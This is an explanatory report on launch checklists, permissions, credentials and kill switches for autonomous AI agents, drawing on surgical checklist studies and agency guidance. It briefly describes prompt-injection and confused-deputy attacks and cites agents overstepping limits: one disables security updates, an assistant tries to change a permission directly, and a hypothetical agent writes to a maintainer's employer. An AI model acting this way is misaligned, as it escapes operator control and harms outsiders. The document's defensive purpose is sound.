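# Pre-launch safety checklists for autonomous AI systems in public use, and who should test them

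## Autonomous AI systems in public use and what a launch changes

An autonomous AI system, or agent, is an AI model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions without a person approving each one. Agents in public use post on forums, send email, change code, spend money and deal with people outside the organisation that runs them. A launch checklist is a short list of conditions, each backed by evidence, that an agent must meet before it does any of this. Some conditions concern the kill switch, a set of controls outside the agent that stops all of its activity. It also matters who checks the conditions, because an independent tester, who did not build the agent and does not answer to those who did, has less to lose by finding a fault.

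The example here is an invented agent that answers questions and submits fixes in public software projects, where anyone may read the code and propose changes. It has its own account on the site that hosts the projects, a mailbox and a payment card. It works with three sub-agents, takes up to 40 actions a minute, handles 1,000 tasks a week and keeps a queue of 60 scheduled messages, mostly follow-ups to people who reported a fault.

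### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot send an email on its own, but it can produce text that requests an action, such as running a project's tests. The harness, the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts, detects the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces the next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

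Tools are the functions that the harness offers, such as searching code, editing a file, submitting a fix or making a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, separates read-only tools from tools that can write, and tools confined to a closed test environment from tools that can access external systems. A tool that operates a web browser is the hardest to restrict because it allows almost anything a person could do with a mouse and keyboard.

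Memory is information that the harness stores and later gives back to the model. With it, the example agent doesn't need to be given a project's rules twice. Memory can also carry mistakes or private data from one task into the next.

A credential is a key, password or session that lets the agent use an account or service. Attackers steal credentials that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Credentials also keep working after the program that uses them stops, so shutting down the example agent's harness does not disable the mailbox password.

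A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of its task. In the example, one sub-agent reads fault reports, one writes fixes and one runs tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that operators cannot always see such delegation. A scheduled job is an instruction to act at a set time or when an event occurs, such as a new email arriving. The 60 queued messages are scheduled jobs. If an outside mail service holds the queue, it will send them on time even after the model stops running, so a kill switch needs several layers.

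Most builders would recognise this list of parts, but whether safeguards belong on it has been less settled. IMDA added controls and logging to its list of an agent's core components only in the May 2026 version of its framework, after more than 60 companies commented.

### Builder, operator and affected stranger

The builder is the person or team that designed and configured the agent. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it in public and is responsible for it. One programmer may be both. Neither needs to have made the model, which builders often rent from a large AI company.

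*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the model developer, the system deployer (who builds and operates the system around the model) and the user who sets it a goal. In one of its examples, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. The paper proposes agreeing in advance which precautions each party must take, so that after an accident people can find out who omitted one. A launch checklist does a small part of this for a single agent, provided that a named person is responsible for each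 item.

The affected stranger is anyone the agent's actions reach who has no part in running it. For the example agent, this is typically a maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who decides which changes a software project accepts. The maintainer did not choose the agent, cannot see its settings and may be unable to contact the operator.

### Approving, watching and leaving alone

How closely people supervise an agent is a separate choice from what the agent can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and little power. An agent that has many tools but asks before acting has more power and less autonomy. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, and IMDA uses four. Three levels are enough for a launch decision: a person approves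 each action, a person watches and can intervene, or nobody reviews the work while it is under way.

People tire of approving each action an AI system takes, which weakens approval as a safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test by the company, described by the software site Hyrax, in which human reviewers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937. The reviewers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

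The comparison with Anthropic's own classifier deserves some caution because Anthropic used these results to justify a new default in a product it sells. The decline over a session is easier to believe. Shavit and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly, without much thought. Hyrax adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People seem to judge a few large decisions better than a stream of small ones.

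A supervisor with the power to intervene can help only if they notice a problem in time. The example agent takes 40 actions a minute, so a supervisor who takes a two-minute telephone call misses 80 of them. Reading each action for five seconds would take more than three minutes for every minute of the agent's work.

When nobody reviews an autonomous system's work, people may still read its logs afterwards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang note that at the highest level of autonomy they define, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

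An autonomous system, by definition, runs without a person approving every action, but operators often require approval for some actions. For instance, they may require a person's consent only for payments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, provides some evidence of what users do in practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom. Cosmic, a software vendor summarising the same study, reports that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human somewhere in the loop, which leaves roughly a quarter with no apparent human involvement. Software engineering made up half of the activity in the sample.

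### What changes at launch

After launch, the builder no longer controls everything the agent reads, as they did during development. Anyone with a free account can file a fault report in a public software project, and the example agent will read it. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text that tries to give the agent instructions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead a mail-reading agent to download malware. They also describe the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few permissions manipulates into using its greater permissions on their behalf. For example, a stranger with no access to the example agent's payment card could try to get the agent to use it for them by putting instructions in a fault report.

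Ordinary inputs become more varied too. A test set contains the situations its makers thought of, but Shavit and colleagues note that real use also brings many rare events that nobody lists beforehand. They add that small error rates accumulate over long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. They knew of few better approaches than testing the whole agent end to end, in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use.

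A launch also affects people who never agreed to test the system. Colleagues who try out a prototype know that it may fail and whom to tell if it does. A software maintainer who receives a plausible but faulty fix from an AI system may not even know that a machine sent it. The maintainer may spend an evening checking the fix, or may accept it and pass the fault on to everyone who uses the software.

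Finally, some actions cannot be undone. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails outside parties. It also mentions contracts and sales, which create obligations as soon as they are made. Such actions are rare in the data so far. Cosmic reports from Anthropic's study that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* gives messages to external recipients as an example. But if each of the example agent's 1,000 weekly tasks took ten actions, that rate would still mean about 80 irreversible actions a week. The true count would probably be higher, because writing to strangers is a large part of what this agent does.

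### How a launch checklist differs from other safety documents

AI developers already produce several kinds of safety evidence. A capability evaluation measures how well a system performs tasks, usually as its accuracy on a fixed set of problems. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's standing policy that ties its precautions to thresholds of dangerous ability in its models. A launch checklist determines whether one agent, with particular accounts and permissions, may start operating.

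Benchmarks and frameworks written for models can supply evidence for a checklist but cannot replace it. An agent may score highly on every benchmark even though nobody in the operator's organisation knows how to cancel its payment card. A framework written for a model also does not cover tools that a builder later connects to that model.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) is the broadest survey of how much evidence the public can see. It covers 30 agents selected from 95 candidates. Each had to act with some independence, be open to the public, handle general tasks, and either attract wide interest or come from a significant developer. The selection contains 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses set up their own agents.

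The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, using public material up to 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries; 23% replied in some form, and only four entries received substantive comments.

| Finding in the public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Describe a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
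| Describe no way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| Describe no default practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |
| Disclose no results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| Document testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents without a documented way to stop them are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms that do have a stop, the operator can only halt every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The three agents with documented third-party testing are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

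The business platforms generally leave it to their customers, the operators, to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and operators may not know that they have this duty. Six agents send websites an identification string like the Chrome browser's, which makes their traffic resemble a person's.

A lack of public documents does not prove that a company did no testing, since it may test internally without publishing anything, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. They record "none found" where they saw no public information and use "none" only for confirmed absence. For example, the security firm PacketLabs carried out a penetration test (a staged attack in search of weaknesses) on HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot has released neither the method nor the results. The survey also leaves out small and specialised agents, and the products have changed since its closing date, as with the new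 default in Claude Code.

An operator who builds on one of these platforms still cannot tick a checklist item based on a test that may not exist. The operator has to ask the company for the results or run its own test.

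## How checklists prevent failures, and how well they work

An item on a launch checklist is useful only if checking it makes a failure less likely. Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s, and hospitals adopted them widely after 2008. Researchers have since compared the results of more than 200,000 operations with and without checklists. In one study, the death rate fell by almost half after hospitals introduced a checklist, but in a much larger study it hardly changed.

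### What people do differently with a list

A checklist mainly prevents people from omitting steps they already know. Suppose that 20 things must be in place before the example agent starts work, such as a spending limit on its payment card, and that a competent builder forgets each of them 2% of the time. The chance of forgetting at least one is then 33%. If a second person checks the same 20 conditions and catches nine in ten omissions, the chance that at least one remains falls to about 4%. These figures are invented, and the calculation is valid only if mistakes occur independently. It still shows how a checklist can help experts, who rarely forget any one step but have many steps to remember.

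A checklist also makes people stop before doing something they can't reverse. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist that surgical teams use at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. After each point, a mistake becomes harder to correct. Launching an AI agent is a similar point, because the operator cannot recall an email that the agent has sent to a stranger.

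The surgical team confirms the items aloud, so one person asks and another has to answer in front of colleagues. For one item, the anaesthetist has to look at the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, to confirm that it is on the patient and working. Similarly, before a launch, a tester could ask the builder to have the example agent attempt a purchase above its limit. Watching the bank decline the purchase would be better evidence than the builder's memory of having set a limit.

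Checklists also make it easier for junior staff to raise concerns. Instead of questioning a surgeon's judgement, a nurse can point out that nobody has confirmed the patient's identity, a step the team has already agreed to. Before a launch, a newly hired engineer can likewise point to a failed blocking item, a checklist item whose failure stops the launch. This depends on managers being willing to accept a delay. Haynes and colleagues required each hospital in their study to have its administration's support.

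### Lists to follow and lists to confirm

People use checklists in two ways. With a read-do list, they read each step and then carry it out, as when following a recipe. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory and training, then stop to check that they have left nothing out. The surgical checklist is mostly do-confirm. For example, the nurse counts the sponges as usual, and the team later confirms that the count is complete.

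A launch decision needs a do-confirm list, which people go through after they have done the work. Builders prepare an agent over days or weeks, in an order that varies with the project, and a fixed sequence of steps would get in their way. Confirming the work afterwards also allows someone else to check it. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews for NASA, pointed out that pilots who set up an aircraft from memory and then go through the list look at each item twice. Pilots who follow the list step by step during setup look only once, and if they skip a line they may never return to it.

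A read-do list is better in an emergency, because an operator who has to stop the example agent shouldn't have to remember which of its credentials to cancel first. The launch checklist can include an item to confirm that the emergency list exists and that someone other than its author has followed it successfully.

### Lessons from the cockpit

The usual account traces pilots' use of checklists to the 1935 crash of Boeing's Model 299, a prototype bomber that Boeing was demonstrating to the US Army. The crew took off without releasing the gust lock, which keeps wind from moving the control surfaces of a parked aircraft. The plane climbed, stalled and crashed, and two of the men aboard died. The crew was experienced and releasing the lock was easy, but they forgot to do it. The Army's pilots responded with written checklists, and the design later became the B-17 bomber.

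Pilots don't always use checklists properly. Degani and Wiener described crews who read out several items together and gave a single answer to all of them. Some pilots answered from memory without looking at the instrument. Others lost their place when a radio call interrupted them. Much of this happens because pilots who have found a switch in the right position many times expect to find it there again, and may see it there even when it isn't.

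A builder who launches a new agent every week will also start ticking boxes from habit. One remedy is to ask for new evidence at each launch, such as the record of that day's declined payment. The builder could still copy last month's answer, but would have to do it deliberately.

### The medical evidence

Medicine has the best measurements of how well checklists work because hospitals perform many similar operations and record what happens to patients. Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the WHO checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison across almost the entire province. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) went further in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* by introducing the checklist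 in a random order in two Norwegian hospitals.

| Study | Operations or patients | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 8 hospitals | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 101 hospitals | 109,341 before, 106,370 after | 0.71%, 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86%, 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2 hospitals | 2,212 before, 3,083 after | 1.6%, 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9%, 12.4% |

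"Not significant" means chance could plausibly account for the difference. Complication rates are hard to compare across studies because the researchers counted different kinds of complications. The Norwegian figure includes minor ones, for example, while the eight-hospital study counted only major ones.

#### Eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues measured six of the steps on the checklist, including whether patients received antibiotics in the hour before the incision. Teams carried out all six for 34.2% of patients before adopting the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. Even with the checklist, they missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

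Results from single hospitals give some idea of how the checklist worked. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 29.8% to 96.2% of patients, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist could easily have had this effect by reminding staff of a forgotten step. At another, staff completed all six steps for about 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, so better memory for those steps can hardly explain why complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

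The improvement at the second hospital may have come from better communication. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, and the checklist required team members to introduce themselves and discuss the risks of the operation. The improvement may also have come from chance, or from the Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this is only partial evidence against the Hawthorne effect, since the staff knew about the study either way.

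The study also had no separate control group, and the researchers were testing a checklist they had designed themselves, with funding from WHO. They did check that the result did not depend on any single hospital. They also kept the study under a year to leave less time for other changes in care.

#### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. More than a third of the 101 hospitals that Urbach and colleagues studied began using one that April. The study compared three months of operations well before each hospital started using the checklist with three months well after.

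Their result is compatible with a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This excludes a fall of almost half, like the one at the eight hospitals. The observed difference was six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations. If the checklist caused this difference, it prevented about 64 deaths in the three months after its introduction.

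Of the 101 hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after they introduced a checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five such differences at the usual significance threshold. A hospital that looked only at its own figures might therefore have credited the checklist with an improvement that was due to chance. Urbach and colleagues suspect that such hospitals submit their results to journals more often than hospitals where nothing changed.

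Advocates of the checklist objected in a response published by Longwoods, saying that the study's method and conclusions troubled them and that its publication might harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada to help hospitals adopt the checklist, so he knew the subject but also had a stake in the answer. Urbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took complications from administrative records, which are less accurate than a review of patients' charts, although deaths are much harder to miscount.

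#### Norway

Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had yet shown that a surgical checklist works. The Norwegian trial did, using a stepped design in which five surgical departments started using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart, in random order. If complications had been falling for some unrelated reason, such as a new drug, they would also have fallen in the departments still waiting to start.

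The proportion of operations with complications fell by 7.5 percentage points, or about one fewer operation with complications in every 13. This figure includes all later operations, even those in which the team ignored the checklist. The improvement was larger when Haugen and colleagues counted only the 2,263 operations in which the team used all three parts, where the complication rate was 11.5%. The 7.5-point figure is safer to quote because teams may skip a checklist when a patient is in danger and they have no time, and leaving out those operations makes the checklist look better than it is.

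Some of the fall came from a change in the patients. Bone and joint surgery, which is far less risky than heart surgery, made up 32.7% of operations before the checklist and 55.3% of the later operations in which teams used the whole checklist. After the researchers adjusted for the type of surgery, the patient's health and other factors, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist. But the trial covered only five departments in two hospitals, so local conditions may have affected the results. General surgery, one of the five departments, showed no significant improvement.

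#### Intensive care

In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) studied a programme to reduce infections from central venous catheters, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart. The study covered 103 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five precautions: washing hands, covering the patient and doctor with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed.

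The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter in one patient for one day) within 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero and stayed there, partly because a typical unit recorded only about 500 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4 per 1,000, such a unit would average fewer than one infection in that time, so many units would have had none. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals, the reduction was still large, at 66%.

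The checklist was one part of the programme. Hospitals also trained their staff, put the necessary supplies on one cart, discussed every day whether patients still needed their catheters, and told the teams how many infections had occurred. If a doctor skipped a precaution, the rules required the procedure to stop unless it was an emergency. Doctors could use the disinfectant on the checklist, chlorhexidine, only if they could find it. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the researchers wrote to the chief executives, 64% stocked it on the carts.

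Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of the programme separately, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist. They also had no control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme. But the infection counts came from hospital specialists who were independent of the staff carrying out the programme.

### Why the results differ

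Study design explains part of the disagreement. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from other improvements in the same period. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, lists only before-and-after and other observational designs. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*, an earlier review of hospital checklists in general, judged all five of its intensive-care studies and both of its emergency-department studies to be at high risk of bias. But design does not explain all of the disagreement, because the Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison and found almost no effect, while the randomised Norwegian trial found a substantial effect on complications.

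Checklists also have less to add in hospitals that already perform the steps. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the four hospitals in poorer locations and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four in rich countries, where the change was not statistically significant. The result for deaths in rich countries is therefore closer to Ontario's than the overall result is, although complications fell in both groups.

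Whether teams actually used the checklist is another likely reason. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals themselves always reported using it in at least 98% of operations. The title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reflects doubts about such figures, and the article summarises an editorial on the study by Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, but where teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the list, and did not fall among the others.

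That contrast probably exaggerates the benefit of completing the list, as Urbach and colleagues say. A team rushing to save a bleeding patient may leave the list unfinished, and that patient is more likely to die regardless of the list. Nurses in the Norwegian trial recorded full use in 73.4% of operations, which is lower than Ontario's figure and easier to believe.

Training may account for some of the rest. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals had a special programme to introduce the checklist, but the province required no formal team training and each hospital made its own arrangements. Urbach and colleagues observe that, apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies with large effects either involved extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered the patient's whole stay. According to *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*,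 planners in South Carolina later offered a voluntary twelve-part programme to every hospital in the state that performed surgery, because they had concluded that the checklist would work only if surgical teams changed their behaviour.

Training doesn't guarantee better outcomes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which hospitals combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%, and wound infections barely changed overall. But wound infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% among patients who had bowel surgery, where the high initial rate left more infections for the checklist to prevent.

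The evidence suggests that checklists can reduce complications when teams actually use them and the items remind people of effective steps they often miss. The effect on deaths is less certain. Requiring everyone to use a checklist and relying on them to report whether they did has produced little measurable benefit. An operator who requires a launch checklist should therefore review the evidence that items were completed, at least for those that could stop the launch.

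### Launch reviews and the choice of items

Software companies use checklists when deciding whether to launch a product, a decision much like launching an agent. At Google, engineers who specialise in launches take product teams through questions such as what will happen if far more people than expected use the service on its first day. The company's engineers say they keep the list short by requiring a reason for each question, ideally an earlier launch that went wrong. At one time, a vice-president had to approve each new question.

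Amazon's cloud business holds operational readiness reviews. Its engineers investigate serious failures and turn the lessons into questions that other teams answer before a launch and again as the service changes. Teams can then learn from failures they never experienced. Each question also has a reason behind it, which helps when a builder under pressure asks why the launch has to wait.

Medical sources recommend similar rules. Checklists need to be short, extremely simple and tested in real conditions, according to *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*, the Harvard School of Public Health's announcement of the eight-hospital results. The consultancy newsletter *What’s New in the Patient Safety World*, from Patient Safety Solutions, advises leaving out steps that people seldom forget. This advice is an opinion, not an experimental result, but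 it fits Degani and Wiener's observation that people pay less attention the more often they confirm something that is always in order.

For an agent, an item belongs on the launch checklist if leaving it undone could cause serious harm, if people have overlooked it before or easily might, and if someone can settle it with evidence. It also needs a named person who can correct the fault. Applied to the example agent, the rule gives results like these:

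| Possible item | Include it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The bank declines a payment above the card's limit | Yes | A builder can forget the limit, and one test payment settles the matter |
| The operator can cancel the 60 queued messages while the agent is shut down | Yes | An outside mail service may hold them, which is easy to overlook |
| The model is connected to the harness | No | The agent cannot run without it, so nobody will launch with this undone |
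| The agent behaves responsibly | No | No single piece of evidence can settle it; testers need to break it into specific behaviours |
| The agent's messages use consistent formatting | No | A mistake would do little harm, and ordinary quality checks can catch it |

Operators of agents have a shorter history of failures to learn from than surgeons or pilots, but they can also draw on incidents elsewhere and faults found in their own tests. A fault found a week before launch justifies a checklist item as much as one that reached the public, and it does much less harm. Operators should also remove outdated items. If the example agent no longer has a payment card, the question about its spending limit only distracts from the others.

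### What carries over to AI agents

The medical studies measured patient outcomes, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how many agent failures a checklist would prevent. The reasoning about forgotten steps still applies, because people choose an agent's permissions, set its limits and decide who will respond if it misbehaves. They can forget any of these steps, just as a flight crew can forget to release a gust lock.

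Checklists are easier to enforce in software than in hospitals. A hospital has to rely on people to say whether they used the list, but an operator can set up the release process so that the agent will not start until certain test results are on file. This prevents the kind of box-ticking without doing the checks that people suspected in Ontario. It works only for conditions that a program can test, and the program can be wrong. A person still has to judge whether the test covered the right thing.

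Developers of agents also lack the proven practices that surgeons have. According to Haynes and colleagues, research before 2009 had shown that giving antibiotics at the right time reduces wound infections by 33% to 88%. The five precautions in Michigan came from national guidelines and had good evidence behind them. These checklists made staff more likely to do things that worked. A launch checklist for an agent may include a safeguard that nobody has tested to the same standard, and carrying it out perfectly may still bring little benefit.

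The list's effect is also harder to measure. The eight-hospital study needed almost 7,700 patients, and an operator who launches one agent a month would take more than 600 years to reach that many launches. A more practical measure is how often an item fails its first check. If the spending-limit test fails in two of 20 launches, the operator has found two faults by using the list before the public found them. An item that never fails may be unnecessary, or people may have stopped checking it properly, so someone should find out which before removing it.

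An agent can change after it passes the checklist. The supplier may replace the model, the builder may add a tool, and the agent's memory fills with material that did not exist when it was tested. Surgical teams repeat their checklist for every patient. An operator should repeat the relevant items after each such change, as Amazon's teams do when their services change.

No checklist can cover behaviour that nobody has thought of. Suppose a maintainer rejects one of the example agent's fixes and the agent responds by writing to the maintainer's employer. The agent could do this even if its credentials, spending limit and message queue all met the checklist's requirements. The operator can add a check for such behaviour only after someone has discovered it by testing the agent or watching it at work.

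## Limits to set before launch: purpose, permissions, identity and spending

An operator can't foresee everything an agent might do wrong, but can restrict what it can do. If the example agent's mail service delivers messages only to people who wrote to it first, the agent cannot email a maintainer's employer, even if nobody thought it might try. Nine items on the launch checklist set such limits. They cover the agent's purpose, permissions, credentials, spending and speed, irreversible actions, backups, public label, the rules of the sites it uses, and the person in charge.

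### Official advice on limits

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The example agent may not meet that standard, because it writes to strangers and has a payment card. The agencies list more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them, so an operator still has to decide which ones, if unmet, should stop a launch.

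The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published its own interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to decide first how much autonomy the work requires, then write down what the agent may and may not do, including "red lines" it must never cross. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

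NIST, the US standards institute, has concentrated on identity, meaning how a service can tell which agent is making a request and what that agent may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

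This advice rests mainly on expert judgement, long experience with ordinary computer accounts and a few recent incidents. The agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NCSC helped write the six-agency guidance.

### Why written instructions are not enough

An operator can set a $50 payment limit in the model's instructions, in the harness, or with the bank. If the limit is only in the instructions and the model requests a $500 payment anyway, the harness sends it and the bank accepts it. A harness programmed with the limit refuses the payment, whatever text led the model to request it. The bank's limit still works if the harness has a bug, or if the agent types the card number into a web page instead of using its payment tool.

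Models usually follow their instructions, so a short test can easily miss this weakness. Suppose an agent breaks a particular instruction at random in one task out of 1,000. A tester who runs 50 tasks has a 95% chance of seeing no violation. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a week after launch, the chance of at least one violation in the first week is 63%.

Instructions can fail even when no one attacks the system. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that an agent may interpret a goal too literally, and that during a long task the harness may compress earlier text and lose an important constraint. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes a company's test of an assistant built to file requests for access to data. A tester told it that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request,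 the assistant tried to change the permission directly.

Prompt injection is another risk, because the model receives both the operator's instructions and strangers' input as text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also note that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective.

The NCSC therefore advises organisations not to rely on prompting alone. Limits in the harness or the service also have faults, mostly because people misconfigure them. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies told developers to expect agents to find such mistakes frequently, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Enforced limits are also crude. A bank can decline a payment of $500, but it cannot tell whether a payment of $40 is sensible, and a mail service cannot reliably recognise an unfair accusation. Operators should enforce any limit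 they can express as a number or a list, but they still need instructions for matters of judgement.

### Purpose and permissions

A written purpose states what the agent is for, what it must never do and when it must ask before acting. The example agent's purpose might be to answer questions and submit fixes in 12 listed projects. The agent must not publish anything about a person, contact people who have not contacted it, or change its own settings. The six agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules like these.

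To test the purpose, a tester can write down 20 possible tasks and ask the builder and the operator to sort them separately into "allowed", "forbidden" and "ask first". If they disagree about several, the purpose is too vague to pass. A purpose can also fail if it names only a result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that is told to keep a computer system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. If the example agent's only goal were to get as many fixes accepted as possible, it might send maintainers hundreds of trivial ones.

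Permissions turn part of the purpose into enforced limits. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of the agent gets only the access that its work requires. The example agent and its three sub-agents could divide the work like this:

| Part | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent that reads fault reports | Read reports in the 12 projects | Send messages, change files, use the card |
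| Sub-agent that writes fixes | Edit a private copy of the code | Submit the fix, open the mailbox |
| Sub-agent that runs tests | Run code in a closed environment | Use the internet or any credential |
| Main agent | Submit fixes for review, answer people who wrote first, make small payments | Accept its own fixes, delete a project, change any permission |

The sub-agent that reads fault reports is the most exposed to text from strangers, so it has no tool that can change anything. This reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not remove it, because a planted instruction could still reach the main agent through the sub-agent's summary.

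The permissions check passes if every permission is needed for a task and the services block everything else. A tester should log in with the agent's own credentials, without involving the model, and try something the agent should not be able to do, such as deleting a project. Asking the agent to delete the project would test only the model's behaviour, since an agent that declines may still have permission to do it.

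Permissions often fail because they grow over time. In a scenario from the six agencies, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies also describe systems that check permissions once at startup and keep relying on the result. A tester can check for this fault by withdrawing a permission while the agent is running and seeing whether the agent's next attempt to use it fails.

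### Identity and credentials

People often let an agent use their own passwords because it is the fastest way to get it working. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, explains that the agent can then reach everything its owner can, and nobody can tell from the logs which of the two acted. For local agents that run under a person's user account, NIST suggests a hardened harness or a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what the agent can reach).

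In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent should have its own identity whether it works for an organisation or for one person. If it does a job for an organisation, its identity should have permissions for that job. If it does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, so that the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. The example agent does a job for its operator, so it needs its own accounts and should not use an employee's login.

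Credentials should expire soon after the agent stops needing them. Many services issue keys that work for anyone who holds them, and NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. A thief who finds a key in an old log may still be able to use it if it lasts a year, but a key that lasts an hour will usually have expired. Some services can also tie a credential to one machine, so a copy won't work elsewhere.

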